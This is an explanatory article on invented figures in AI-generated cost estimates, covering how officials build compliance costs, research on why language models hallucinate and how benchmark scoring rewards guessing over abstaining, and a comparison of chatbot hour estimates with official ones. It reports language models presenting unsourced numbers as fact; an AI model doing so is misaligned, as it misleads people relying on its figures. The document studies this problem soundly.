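# Invented figures in AI-generated cost estimates and model debates

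## What a cost estimate is made of, and when a figure counts as invented

An invented figure is a number that someone states as a fact or an informed estimate with no source or calculation behind it. It is still invented if it happens to be close to the truth. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce such figures when a user asks what a regulation, public programme or investment will cost. They usually answer with a precise amount, whether or not they have anything to base it on. A grounded figure, by contrast, is one that a reader can trace to a named source or recompute from inputs that have one. To trace a figure, the reader needs its provenance, which is the record of its source, date, unit and population, and of any calculation applied to it.

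Invented cost figures are hard to tell from honest ones because nobody can look up the true cost of a rule that has not yet taken effect. Every figure for it, including official ones, is someone's estimate based on assumptions. Recognizing an invented figure therefore takes some knowledge of how people produce honest ones.

### How officials build a compliance cost

A compliance cost is what firms or agencies spend to meet a rule. Much of it is staff time, so officials begin with the burden hours, the working hours they expect a rule's paperwork or duties to take, and multiply them by an hourly wage. The SEC's *Updated Methodology for Calculating Occupational Hourly Rates* (2025) is a recent memorandum on this step from the staff of the US securities regulator. Multiplying again by the number of firms gives the total for the first year:

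hours per firm × hourly wage × number of firms = first-year cost

One worked example comes from California, where the Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives residents rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. In 2020 voters amended the act and created an agency to write the detailed rules. State law requires that agency to assess the economic effects of any large package of rules, and it hired a team of economists to do so. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the proposed package.

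One of the new duties was the risk assessment, a document in which a firm weighs the benefits of using people's personal information against the danger to their privacy. After talking to people in industry, Behnke and colleagues estimated the extra work at 120 hours per firm. They averaged the hourly pay of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get a wage of about $56.40. Multiplying that by 120 hours gives $6,768 per firm. They did not know how many firms the duty would reach, so they ran three scenarios over the 52,326 firms they estimated the privacy law covers.

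| Scenario | Share of covered firms | Firms | First-year cost at $6,768 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 13,082 | $89 million |
| Medium | 50% | 26,163 | $177 million |
| High | 100% | 52,326 | $354 million |

The three totals average about $207 million, which Behnke and colleagues took as their main estimate. Averaging the totals for 25, 50 and 100 per cent amounts to assuming that 58 per cent of covered firms must comply, a share for which nobody gave a reason. A month earlier, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Assessment* (2024), a set of draft estimates for the agency's board, had listed only the top of the range, $354 million, as an upper bound. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article that also has three language models estimate the hours for the same rules, objects to the averaging and prefers the total for full coverage.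 Both figures are official and rest on the same hours and wages, so readers need to know the scenario behind either one to interpret it.

Each input is open to dispute. The 120 hours cover only the work the new rules would add to existing legal requirements; a complete risk assessment typically takes months. The wage gives the three occupations equal weight because the economists could not tell how the work would be divided. If lawyers did half of it and the other two groups a quarter each, the blended wage would be $67.45 and the cost per firm $8,094. *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), from the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, relies on a review of the economists' whole assessment that found its pay rates too low for both outside auditors and employees.

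The count of firms, by contrast, is probably too high. It includes 24,667 firms with revenue above about $28 million, 500 registered data brokers, and 27,159 smaller firms in industries that might trade or share the data of 100,000 people or households a year. Behnke and colleagues assumed that every one of those smaller firms does so, and they call the result a likely overestimate. Leaving out firms with fewer than five employees would cut the number of smaller firms to 5,541.

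For later years they assumed that the annual cost would fall from 30 to 15 per cent of the first-year cost, or from about $62 million to about $31 million. To get a single total for a decade, an analyst adds up the yearly costs, usually after discounting them, which means counting a future dollar as worth somewhat less than a present one.

The estimates changed again before the rules became final. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped some of the duties, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* cut the estimated hours for a risk assessment by 10 per cent and the number of firms by 2 per cent. An assessment would then take 108 hours and, at the old wage, cost about $6,090 per firm. The $6,768 estimate is for the rules as the agency proposed them in 2024, so a figure's provenance has to include its date.

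### Four faults that people run together

People call all sorts of bad numbers "made up". The phrase covers four faults, and they need different remedies.

A wrong calculation starts from real inputs and mishandles them. The California Department of Finance (2024) found one when it reviewed the privacy assessment. The economists had projected that state tax revenue would eventually rise by $6 billion, or 0.3 per cent, which could only be right if the state took in about $2 trillion a year. The department put the real share at 2 to 3 per cent. The American Action Forum, an advocacy group, describes a cruder case in which federal officials multiplied totals that they should have added; the correct answer was 7.1 million hours. Anyone who has the inputs can find mistakes like these by redoing the calculation.

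A misquoted figure is sound in its source but copied wrongly. The writer changes a digit, drops a unit or takes a part for the whole. The Department of Finance's letter seems to contain an example. Behnke and colleagues expected two continuing costs to the state: $63,000 a year for half of an analyst's time and $66,035 for handling consumer complaints. The department's summary gives $66,035 as the entire continuing cost. The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2025 form, the *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, gives the sum of the two, $129,035. Writing that a risk assessment costs a firm $6,768 "a year" is the same type of mistake, because that amount is for the first year only.

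In a false attribution, the cited source exists but does not contain the number. Suppose a briefing credits Behnke and colleagues with an estimate of what the rules would cost firms that operate only in Nevada. They deliberately excluded firms with no physical presence in California from their analysis, so the estimate cannot be theirs. The number may still be a real one from another study, in which case the writer only needs to correct the reference. A reader can find the error by opening the cited document, but must search further to learn where the number came from.

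If that search finds no origin and the writer cannot show a calculation, the Nevada figure is invented. A figure's precision doesn't show whether it was invented, since "$11,340 per firm" looks better researched than "about $10,000" but may have just as little behind it. An invented figure can also carry a false citation, and a reader who stops checking once the citation fails won't know whether the figure is misattributed or has no basis.

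An honest estimate with stated inputs has none of these faults, even if it later proves badly wrong. The 120 hours may be far off, but Behnke and colleagues state the number and its source (contacts in industry), admit what they could not estimate and show the multiplication. A critic who thinks 200 hours is more realistic can redo the calculation and get $11,280 per firm. The critic could not do this with an invented figure, because it has no inputs to replace.

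Some official inputs come close to being invented. The agency explains its 10 per cent cut in hours by citing its "knowledge and expertise" and listing the requirements it had removed. For the rules on automated decisions, Behnke and colleagues assumed 240 to 360 hours per firm, or four to six hours a day for 60 working days, largely from their own understanding of the task. Nobody measured either quantity. They still don't count as invented, because the reader knows whose judgement each one is, what it applies to and roughly how its author reached it. If a later writer repeats "360 hours" as a finding, readers lose that information and the number looks more reliable than it is.

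### How far to trust official estimates

A figure with good provenance can still be inaccurate. The most useful evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies must estimate the burden that each of their forms and reporting requirements places on the public. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) covers the 50 information requests with the most burden hours at each of four agencies: the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects taxes, and the departments of Agriculture, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. In 76 of the 200 requests, the agency had not converted the hours into dollars. The White House budget office requires that conversion but had approved all 76 requests.

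Agencies that did price the hours often left out benefits such as insurance and paid leave. They added benefits to the wage in 35 of the 119 requests in which employees would do the work for an employer. GAO calculated that adding benefits at 33 per cent of wages would raise the cost of the time state employees spend on food-assistance paperwork from $356 million to $474 million. Behnke and colleagues also left benefits out of their $207 million estimate for risk assessments, and the same addition would raise it to about $275 million.

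The estimates of hours have even weaker support. Only the IRS reported surveying the people who do the work, and only for its two largest requests. In the other cases that GAO studied closely, officials used existing data where available and professional judgement otherwise. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, assumed that a pharmacist needs about 5 seconds to give a patient a medication guide. It changed the estimate to 3 minutes, 36 times as long, after a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists have to print the guides on site. Few estimates are checked this way. Agencies reported some consultation beyond the formal public notice for 113 of the 200 requests, and the consultation concerned the burden hours in only 6 of those.

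GAO also found arithmetic mistakes. The Department of Transportation left 30 seconds out of its time estimate for one inspection task, which understated the yearly burden by about 450,000 hours. The Department of Agriculture gave two different costs for the same food-labelling records in one document, $358.7 million and $192.9 million. Its own assumptions led to a third figure, $463.2 million. At Health and Human Services, 6 of the 50 requests contained calculation errors, and in 19 the hours on the government's public website differed from those in the supporting document. All of these errors had passed several layers of review, ending with the budget office.

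GAO chose the largest requests and checked the full calculations and assumptions of only eight, so these cases can't be used to estimate a general error rate. The errors ran in both directions, so they don't justify raising every official figure. The budget office has since told agencies to include benefits in the wage, though according to GAO, Health and Human Services was still working on its review process in January 2026. The review supports limited trust in official estimates. They normally show their inputs, which is an advantage over a bare number, but the hours may be little more than a considered guess, and a careful reader redoes the multiplication before quoting the result.

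### Two forms of debate between models

A cost figure from one language model can also reach other models through multi-agent debate. Each participant, which may be another instance of the same model or a different model, generates a position, receives the others' arguments as input and then generates a new answer. The procedure has two main forms.

In one form of debate, the instances try to reach agreement. Each instance first answers the question alone, then receives the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a set number of rounds, the organisers take the answer that all or most of the instances give. No instance has a side to defend, and no outsider decides. If the question is what a rule will cost, the instances are supposed to converge on the figure itself.

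In the other form of debate, two instances take turns defending opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner from the transcript. This format suits questions on which the debaters have more knowledge than the judge, since pointing out the other side's mistakes helps a debater win. Cost figures in these debates are usually evidence that a debater cites to persuade the judge.

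## How a language model produces a figure it has no source for

Researchers have studied four causes of unsupported output from language models: gaps in the training text, tests that reward guessing, a bias towards small digits, and specialised training on documents full of numbers. They usually call this output hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood, so counts of hallucinations leave out invented figures that happen to be true.

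### Facts that appear only once in the training text

Developers first pretrain a language model, adjusting it until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a huge collection of text. Every possible sentence then has some probability of appearing in the model's output. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model that predicts text well must generate falsehoods at a certain rate, even if all its training text is true.

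The proof concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The product of two numbers is not arbitrary, because a rule determines it.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of arbitrary facts, counting repeats, and 200 of them appear only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of one-off items in a sample to estimate the share of future items that will be new. Here it implies that about 20 per cent of the statements people go on to write will be absent from the training text. Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in real text. Statements from the training text make up only about 80 per cent of what people write, so they can make up only about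 80 per cent of a calibrated model's output. The other 20 per cent must be statements absent from the training text. Nearly all of these will be false, because plausible false statements far outnumber true ones and the training text provides no way to tell them apart.

The full bound subtracts some corrections from the share of one-off facts:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

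Here n is the number of training documents, and the bound holds for at least 99 per cent of randomly drawn training sets. Miscalibration is how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies. The other two corrections are small when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training text is large. Kalai and Vempala also assume that the documents are drawn independently at random from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one arbitrary fact and no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. They further assume that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

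Users do prompt models, and models can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to cover both. In their setting each question has one right answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers. The training text either gives that answer or contains a reply such as "I don't know". Their bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

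The term s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If there are a billion training examples and 20 per cent of them are birthdays that appear only once, the corrections for E and N come to about half a percentage point each, and a calibrated model gives a wrong date at least 19 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum.

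The proof turns the text generator into a classifier. The classifier receives an even mix of valid answers and random wrong ones, and labels an answer valid if the model's probability for it is above a threshold. A calibrated model that rarely generated errors would sort this mix well. But no classifier can reliably sort birthdays that never appeared in the training text, and the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's.

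*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports experiments that found the predicted relation between one-off facts, miscalibration and false output. The strength of the relation varied so much with model type, model size and data that the paper reports only the general pattern. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect errors on rare facts, but nobody can use it to calculate how often a particular chatbot will get a cost wrong.

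It also fits some cost figures much better than others.

| What a user asks for | Does the argument apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The $6,768 per firm that Behnke and colleagues estimated for a risk assessment | Largely | Few documents contain it, and general knowledge does not determine it |
| A national total that hundreds of news stories repeat | No | The model meets it many times in training |
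| The product of 120 hours and a $56.40 wage | No | A rule determines it |
| The cost of a bill that nobody has assessed | Not directly | There is no published figure for a model to learn |

Even the $6,768 is not wholly arbitrary. A model that has learned from many similar assessments can generate an hourly wage of $56 rather than $5,600, because wages follow patterns. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on Kalai and Vempala's work, describes a weaker version of their assumption, in which an unseen statement may be more likely than average to be true, up to a fixed factor. That version suits costs better, because patterns in similar assessments help a model get the order of magnitude right. This makes an invented figure more believable, but it does not supply the figure in an official document.

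The proof does not cover a bill that nobody has assessed, because there is no correct figure for the model to get wrong. Kalai and Vempala note that prompts of this kind, such as a request for the names of 15 elves from a made-up place, can also cause hallucinations. A question about the bill's cost calls for a number, even though there is none to recall.

A finished product can still avoid inventing figures. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for sums and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise calls hallucinations avoidable because models can abstain. Pretraining explains why models tend to invent figures, but not why later training doesn't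 remove that tendency.

### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

In post-training, the stage after pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and make fewer false statements. They can also train it to say that it does not know instead of guessing, which is called abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage abstention.

Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore scores higher on average than an abstention whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

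Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points and an abstention still earns 0, the average score for a guess is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model gains by answering only if its confidence exceeds 75 per cent.

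| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed | Average score at 5% confidence | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | +0.05 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.90 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2.80 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −8.50 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

A model's guess at an exact cost it has not learned belongs in the 5 per cent column at best. Guessing is still better than not answering under ordinary scoring, but any of the three penalties would make not answering the better choice.

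*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still ranked slightly higher on accuracy alone.

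They then used the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to see how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary scoring the safeguard reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model used the second answer to pick the better of the two and never abstained.)

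All four models abstained more often as the stated penalty for an error rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. Stating the penalty therefore changes a model's behaviour without making its confidence accurate.

The experiment shows which methods a given scoring system favours, but not that scoring caused the overconfidence, since nobody trained one model under each system and compared them. Kalai and colleagues' three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also do not account for the size of an error. A cost estimate 5 per cent too high does much less harm than one 50 times too high, but both would count as wrong. Still, the incentive to guess follows from the arithmetic of the scoring, and it remains when a model can search the web, because a guess still scores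 at least as well as an abstention if the search finds nothing. Debates between models can add a similar incentive when judges favour arguments that contain statistics.

### A bias towards small digits

When a model generates a number, it favours some digits over others. In many real collections of numbers, small first digits are the most common. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 per cent for 1 and less than 5 per cent for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text follow this pattern closely, and asked whether models learn it.

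One test used seven kinds of arithmetic and algebra problem, with more than 1,000 examples of each. Across the whole test, the right answers contain every digit from 0 to 9 equally often, so an unbiased model would use each digit about 10 per cent of the time. All six open models tested used small digits too often. Mistral-7B, for example, often used the digit 1 more than 12 per cent of the time and rarely used 8 or 9. In wrong answers, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small. In a separate example, a Llama model was asked to double the last number in a list, 8.26, but used the number before it, 1.81.

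Shao and colleagues looked inside the models to find the source of the bias. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which consists of many simple units called neurons. The researchers converted the state after each layer into a provisional prediction, a technique called the logit lens. The preference for 1 emerged mostly in the last few layers on problems where the model was uncertain. The digit preferences in those layers closely followed the output of the feed-forward part but hardly followed that of the attention part. The researchers then scored every feed-forward neuron by how strongly it favours each digit. The scores, added up across a model, had a correlation of 0.949 with the frequency of the digits in the training text.

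They then switched off the 0.01 per cent of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was generating digits. They tested this in four models on four kinds of problem, and the share of 1s fell in all sixteen combinations, in one case from 21.6 to 10.7 per cent. Accuracy changed little, ranging from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.3. On one set of problems, switching off the neurons corrected 5.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, but overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so it must also have turned about 5.8 per cent from right to wrong.

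This is good evidence that a few neurons push these models towards the digit 1, and weak evidence that the bias causes many of their errors. Shao and colleagues present the corrected answers as proof of a causal link, but they do not claim to have shown that the training text caused the bias, which would require training models on different text. Their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the values set by training), which is small by current standards, and their problems had exact answers. In a cost estimate, digit bias might affect which number a model gives, but it can't explain why the model gives a number at all. A leading 1 doesn't suggest that a figure is invented, because real figures often begin with 1 too.

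### When specialised training adds numbers

The missing-facts argument does not apply when a model only has to summarise a document the user supplies. Anyone can compare the summary with the document and remove whatever is not there. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, but a model can learn to make them. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) examines how fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, affects a model's summaries.

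They distinguish numerical competence, the ability to calculate correctly when the inputs are given, from numerical discipline, the habit of giving no absolute figure when the evidence contains none. It is easy to assume that a model that is better with numbers will also be more careful with them. Li and Liu tested that assumption on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three versions:

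- the original model
- a version fine-tuned on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risks
- a version with further training on 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculations

Each version summarised the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from real 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies send to the securities regulator. Half of the texts contained absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars, and the rest contained none, though some included percentages. A program then flagged every summary containing a currency amount that it could not match to the source text.

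| Summaries with a flagged currency amount | Original model | After financial-writing training | After question and calculation training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts without absolute figures (120) | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Texts with absolute figures (120) | 11.7% | 69.2% | 91.7% |
| All texts (240) | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

These numbers come from the study's tables. Its abstract gives 98 per cent for the version with the most training, which does not match the detailed counts. The 5.4 per cent is also slightly off, because the count is 15 of 240, or 6.3 per cent.

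Even those 15 cases overstate the original model's errors. Fourteen came from real filings that contained figures, where the model had copied amounts correctly but the program flagged them because of how they were written. Two people independently labelled a sample of the summaries to check the program. In the 142 cases compared, the program raised seven false alarms, six of them on the original model, and missed one invented amount, so the near-total failure of the fine-tuned versions is real. The program was much less reliable on amounts without a currency sign, missing 34 of the 73 that both people had marked as unsupported.

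Many of the invented amounts were stock phrases. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37 per cent of the summaries from the version trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" in half of those from the version with the most training. Neither phrase appeared in any summary by the original model. One source text reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142 per cent, but gave no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142 per cent. The version trained on financial writing changed it to 13 per cent and invented revenue of $1.3 billion, an operating cash flow of $1,038 million and a fall in operating income.

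Li and Liu conclude that fine-tuning taught the model what a financial summary normally contains, and that the model then filled in the usual items whether or not the text supplied them. The repeated amounts fit this explanation well. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD", which appeared in 97 per cent of one version's summaries, is weaker evidence. All 80 summaries of synthetic texts with figures contained a stock phrase, but 33 of them had no flagged amount, so a stock phrase could sometimes introduce a real number.

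The study's second conclusion, that training in calculation makes invention worse, needs more caution. The overall rate rose from 82.5 to 90.8 per cent, but the whole increase came from synthetic texts with figures, where flagged summaries rose from 47 to 76 out of 80. On the excerpts from real filings, they fell from 72 to 62 out of 80. Li and Liu define discipline by the texts without absolute figures, and on those the extra training helped slightly, raising the share of summaries with no flagged amount from 3.3 to 10 per cent.

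The version with the most training had also seen 3,500 examples rather than 1,000, so the amount of training could have caused the difference. To test this, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate was 64.6 per cent, 26.2 points below that of the version trained on questions and calculations. They take this as proof that the type of example matters more than the number. However, on synthetic texts the comparison version repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented amounts. Li and Liu say that this fault does not affect the gap, but an artificially low rate makes the gap look larger than it is. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the calculations from that of the finance questions.

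There is even less evidence on models' skill at arithmetic. Li and Liu gave 50 financial calculations to a version trained only on calculations, and it came within 1 per cent of the right answer on 32 per cent of them, while the original model never did. They report no such scores for the fine-tuned versions that wrote the summaries, only ratings such as "medium" and "high". The original model almost never invented an amount, so a model can be bad at arithmetic and still rarely invent figures. Nor is skill at arithmetic evidence that a model will avoid inventing figures when it has none to work from.

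It is unknown how far the result extends to other models. Li and Liu fine-tuned one small model on synthetic examples, and two thirds of the test texts were also synthetic. They suggest that larger models might invent fewer figures, or might invent figures that are harder to spot. The same mechanism could plausibly affect cost estimates. A model trained on impact assessments might learn that they contain hours, wages and totals, and supply all three regardless of the evidence.

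### How often current models invent answers

The rates of that small fine-tuned model are weak evidence about the systems most people use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide. It tests factual recall in fields that include business, law and health. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer lowers the score and an abstention leaves it unchanged.

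When the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By spring 2026 the top net score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model at that time, scored only 20 because it gave so many wrong answers. Before revising the test in October, Artificial Analysis reported later net scores of 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. A model's accuracy minus its net score gives its approximate share of wrong answers.

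| Most accurate model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, before the October revision | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised test | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Models now make far fewer errors, mainly because they know more. Easier questions do not explain the improvement, since the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. The last column is more relevant to invented figures because it shows how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. That rate has also fallen, but it is still more than half for the most accurate model.

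Other current models abstain much more. Artificial Analysis puts the same share at 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. A low share does not prove that a model is knowledgeable. On the earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest share, at 1 per cent. Someone carefully choosing a model for cost questions would look at both accuracy and this share.

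Asking a model about something that doesn't exist resembles asking it for the cost of a bill that nobody has assessed. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models the names of 200 made-up species and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". In 33.6 per cent of all replies, the model classified the species as if it were real. The rate was 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano, about 2.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 92 per cent for a small Llama model. Size alone does not explain these differences, because GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, did best.

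The wording of the question also matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six open models, all well behind the current leaders, with questions about non-existent concepts. The models failed to abstain 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16.2 per cent when asked whether it existed. Asking what a rule will cost resembles the first kind of question, because it presupposes that there is a figure to give. Asking whether anyone has published an estimate resembles the second, and may be the safer way to begin. The models that abstained most on made-up concepts also tended to withhold more answers about real ones.

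All of these tests have an answer key, even if the right response is sometimes "unknown". A forecast of a rule's cost has no answer key, and a model may respond with a reasoned calculation, which none of the tests would detect. We therefore can't use their results to estimate what share of a current model's cost figures are invented.

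## What three models said AI regulations would cost

Few people have published comparisons between official cost estimates and language models' answers. Rinehart published one in March 2025, in the same article that objects to the averaging in California's privacy assessment. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok how many hours a firm would need to comply with three rules.

Two of the rules belong to the California package. One is the risk assessment, and the other requires a firm to tell people before it uses automated technology for significant decisions about them, such as those on jobs or housing, and to let them opt out. The third was a proposal from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It would require companies with AI models or computing clusters above certain technical thresholds to notify BIS every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within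 30 days.

### The estimates in hours

Rinehart told each model to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to the rule and estimate the hours for the first year and for each later year.

| Hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | Claude 450–640, Grok 480–730 |
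| Automated decisions, each later year | 36–108 | 40–150 | Higher than official |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

Some of the official figures are less reliable than they look in a table. For the California rules, for example, the state's economists simply assumed that the later-year hours would be 15 to 30 per cent of the first-year hours.

BIS estimated that the federal rule would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected it to reach "between zero and 15 companies". The figure of 333 hours comes from dividing that total by 15, which gives the lowest number of hours per company that the range allows. Ten companies would have 500 hours each, and five would have 1,000, which is far above the answers from ChatGPT and Grok and fairly close to Claude's. BIS's total is also a yearly burden, so it is an imperfect match for a first-year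 estimate.

Grok tied its estimated hours to specific sections of the proposed rules, Claude split the work into many subcategories, and ChatGPT used fewer categories but explained why the hours were necessary. However, the hours on each line have no source, so the total is ungrounded even when the addition is right.

### The case for asking a model

Rinehart starts from the premise that official estimates are weak, and the GAO review supports him on that point. Three business groups (the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low for the federal rule. Their members have an interest in saying so, but the objection does not depend on any language model.

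Against that background, he offers the models as a "gut check" to supplement existing methods. He calls all of the estimates "heroic" and says that nobody should treat the models' answers as definitive. His claim is modest and reasonable, since even a poor second estimate can draw an official's attention to a task that the first one left out.

Rinehart's larger hope is to use models to simulate firms. California's economists assumed that every firm required to write a risk assessment would spend 120 hours on it, although a small shop and a corporation with its own legal department would face very different amounts of work. A model could answer separately as each of many kinds of business, giving a range of hours. Rinehart takes the idea from Park and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 1,052 people, used the interviews to build a simulation of each person, and measured how well the simulations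 reproduced those people's attitudes and behaviour.

Unlike the March test, that study had information from the people it simulated and a way to check the results against them. A simulated compliance officer that is not based on an interview can draw only on the model's training and the prompt. The variety might still be useful, for instance to find out which kinds of firm a rule would burden most, but someone would also have to ask some real firms.

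### Do the answers show that official figures are too low?

Rinehart concludes that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" and that officials may therefore be systematically underestimating them. The first claim is correct for Claude and Grok on the California rules, where their estimates of the first-year hours needed for a risk assessment were 3.3 to 4.8 times the official number.

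ChatGPT's estimates were often below the official figures or overlapped them. Its figure for the federal rule was 16 per cent below the official one. Most of its first-year range for automated decisions was below the official minimum of 240 hours, and its range for a risk assessment included the official 120 hours. Even in later years, where Rinehart finds all three models' estimates much higher, ChatGPT's 40 to 150 hours for automated decisions largely overlap the official 36 to 108.

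The later years of the risk assessment are a better case. Every model's range for those years lies entirely above the official one, and the official hours are based on an assumed percentage, so they are quite plausibly too low. This result would give an official good reason to ask firms how much work an annual update takes. The models' ranges run from 40 to 240 hours, which is too wide to settle how much higher the figure should be.

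The gap may also have causes other than official optimism. The official 120 hours exclude work that existing law already requires, while a model estimating the hours "needed to comply" may count all the work. The assigned role could also have affected the estimates. Rinehart had every model answer as a compliance officer, and without answers to the same question from models in other roles, such as an agency economist or the owner of a small firm, nobody can tell how much the role affected each estimate.

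At least one model's estimate for the federal rule must be far off, because Claude's 1,140 hours are about four times ChatGPT's 280. If the true burden on a typical company were near either figure, the other would be wrong by a factor of about four, which is more than the gap between the official estimate and any of the models' estimates. No company had complied with the proposal, so there was no measured burden to show which model was closer.

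### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Even if all three models had given high figures throughout, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experts. Averaging several estimates improves accuracy because errors in different directions cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors the estimates share.

Suppose that three models each estimate the costs of many rules, with errors that average zero and have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two models, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the three errors is 3σ² + 6ρσ², because each of the three pairs enters twice. Averaging divides the sum by 3 and therefore its variance by 9:

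variance of the average error = σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3

Averaging the three models' estimates reduces the variance of the error from σ² to 0.33σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.87σ² if the correlation between the errors, ρ, is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration. The standard deviation, which is the typical size of an error, falls by 42 per cent in the first case and 7 per cent in the second. Adding more models would hardly help, because the variance of the average can never fall below ρσ². The formula also leaves out any bias common to all the models, so if each of them overestimates by half, the average does too.

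Nobody seems to have measured ρ for compliance costs. The closest evidence comes from Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models. They measured errors in powers of ten and found that the errors correlated at 0.59 between single answers from different models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model.

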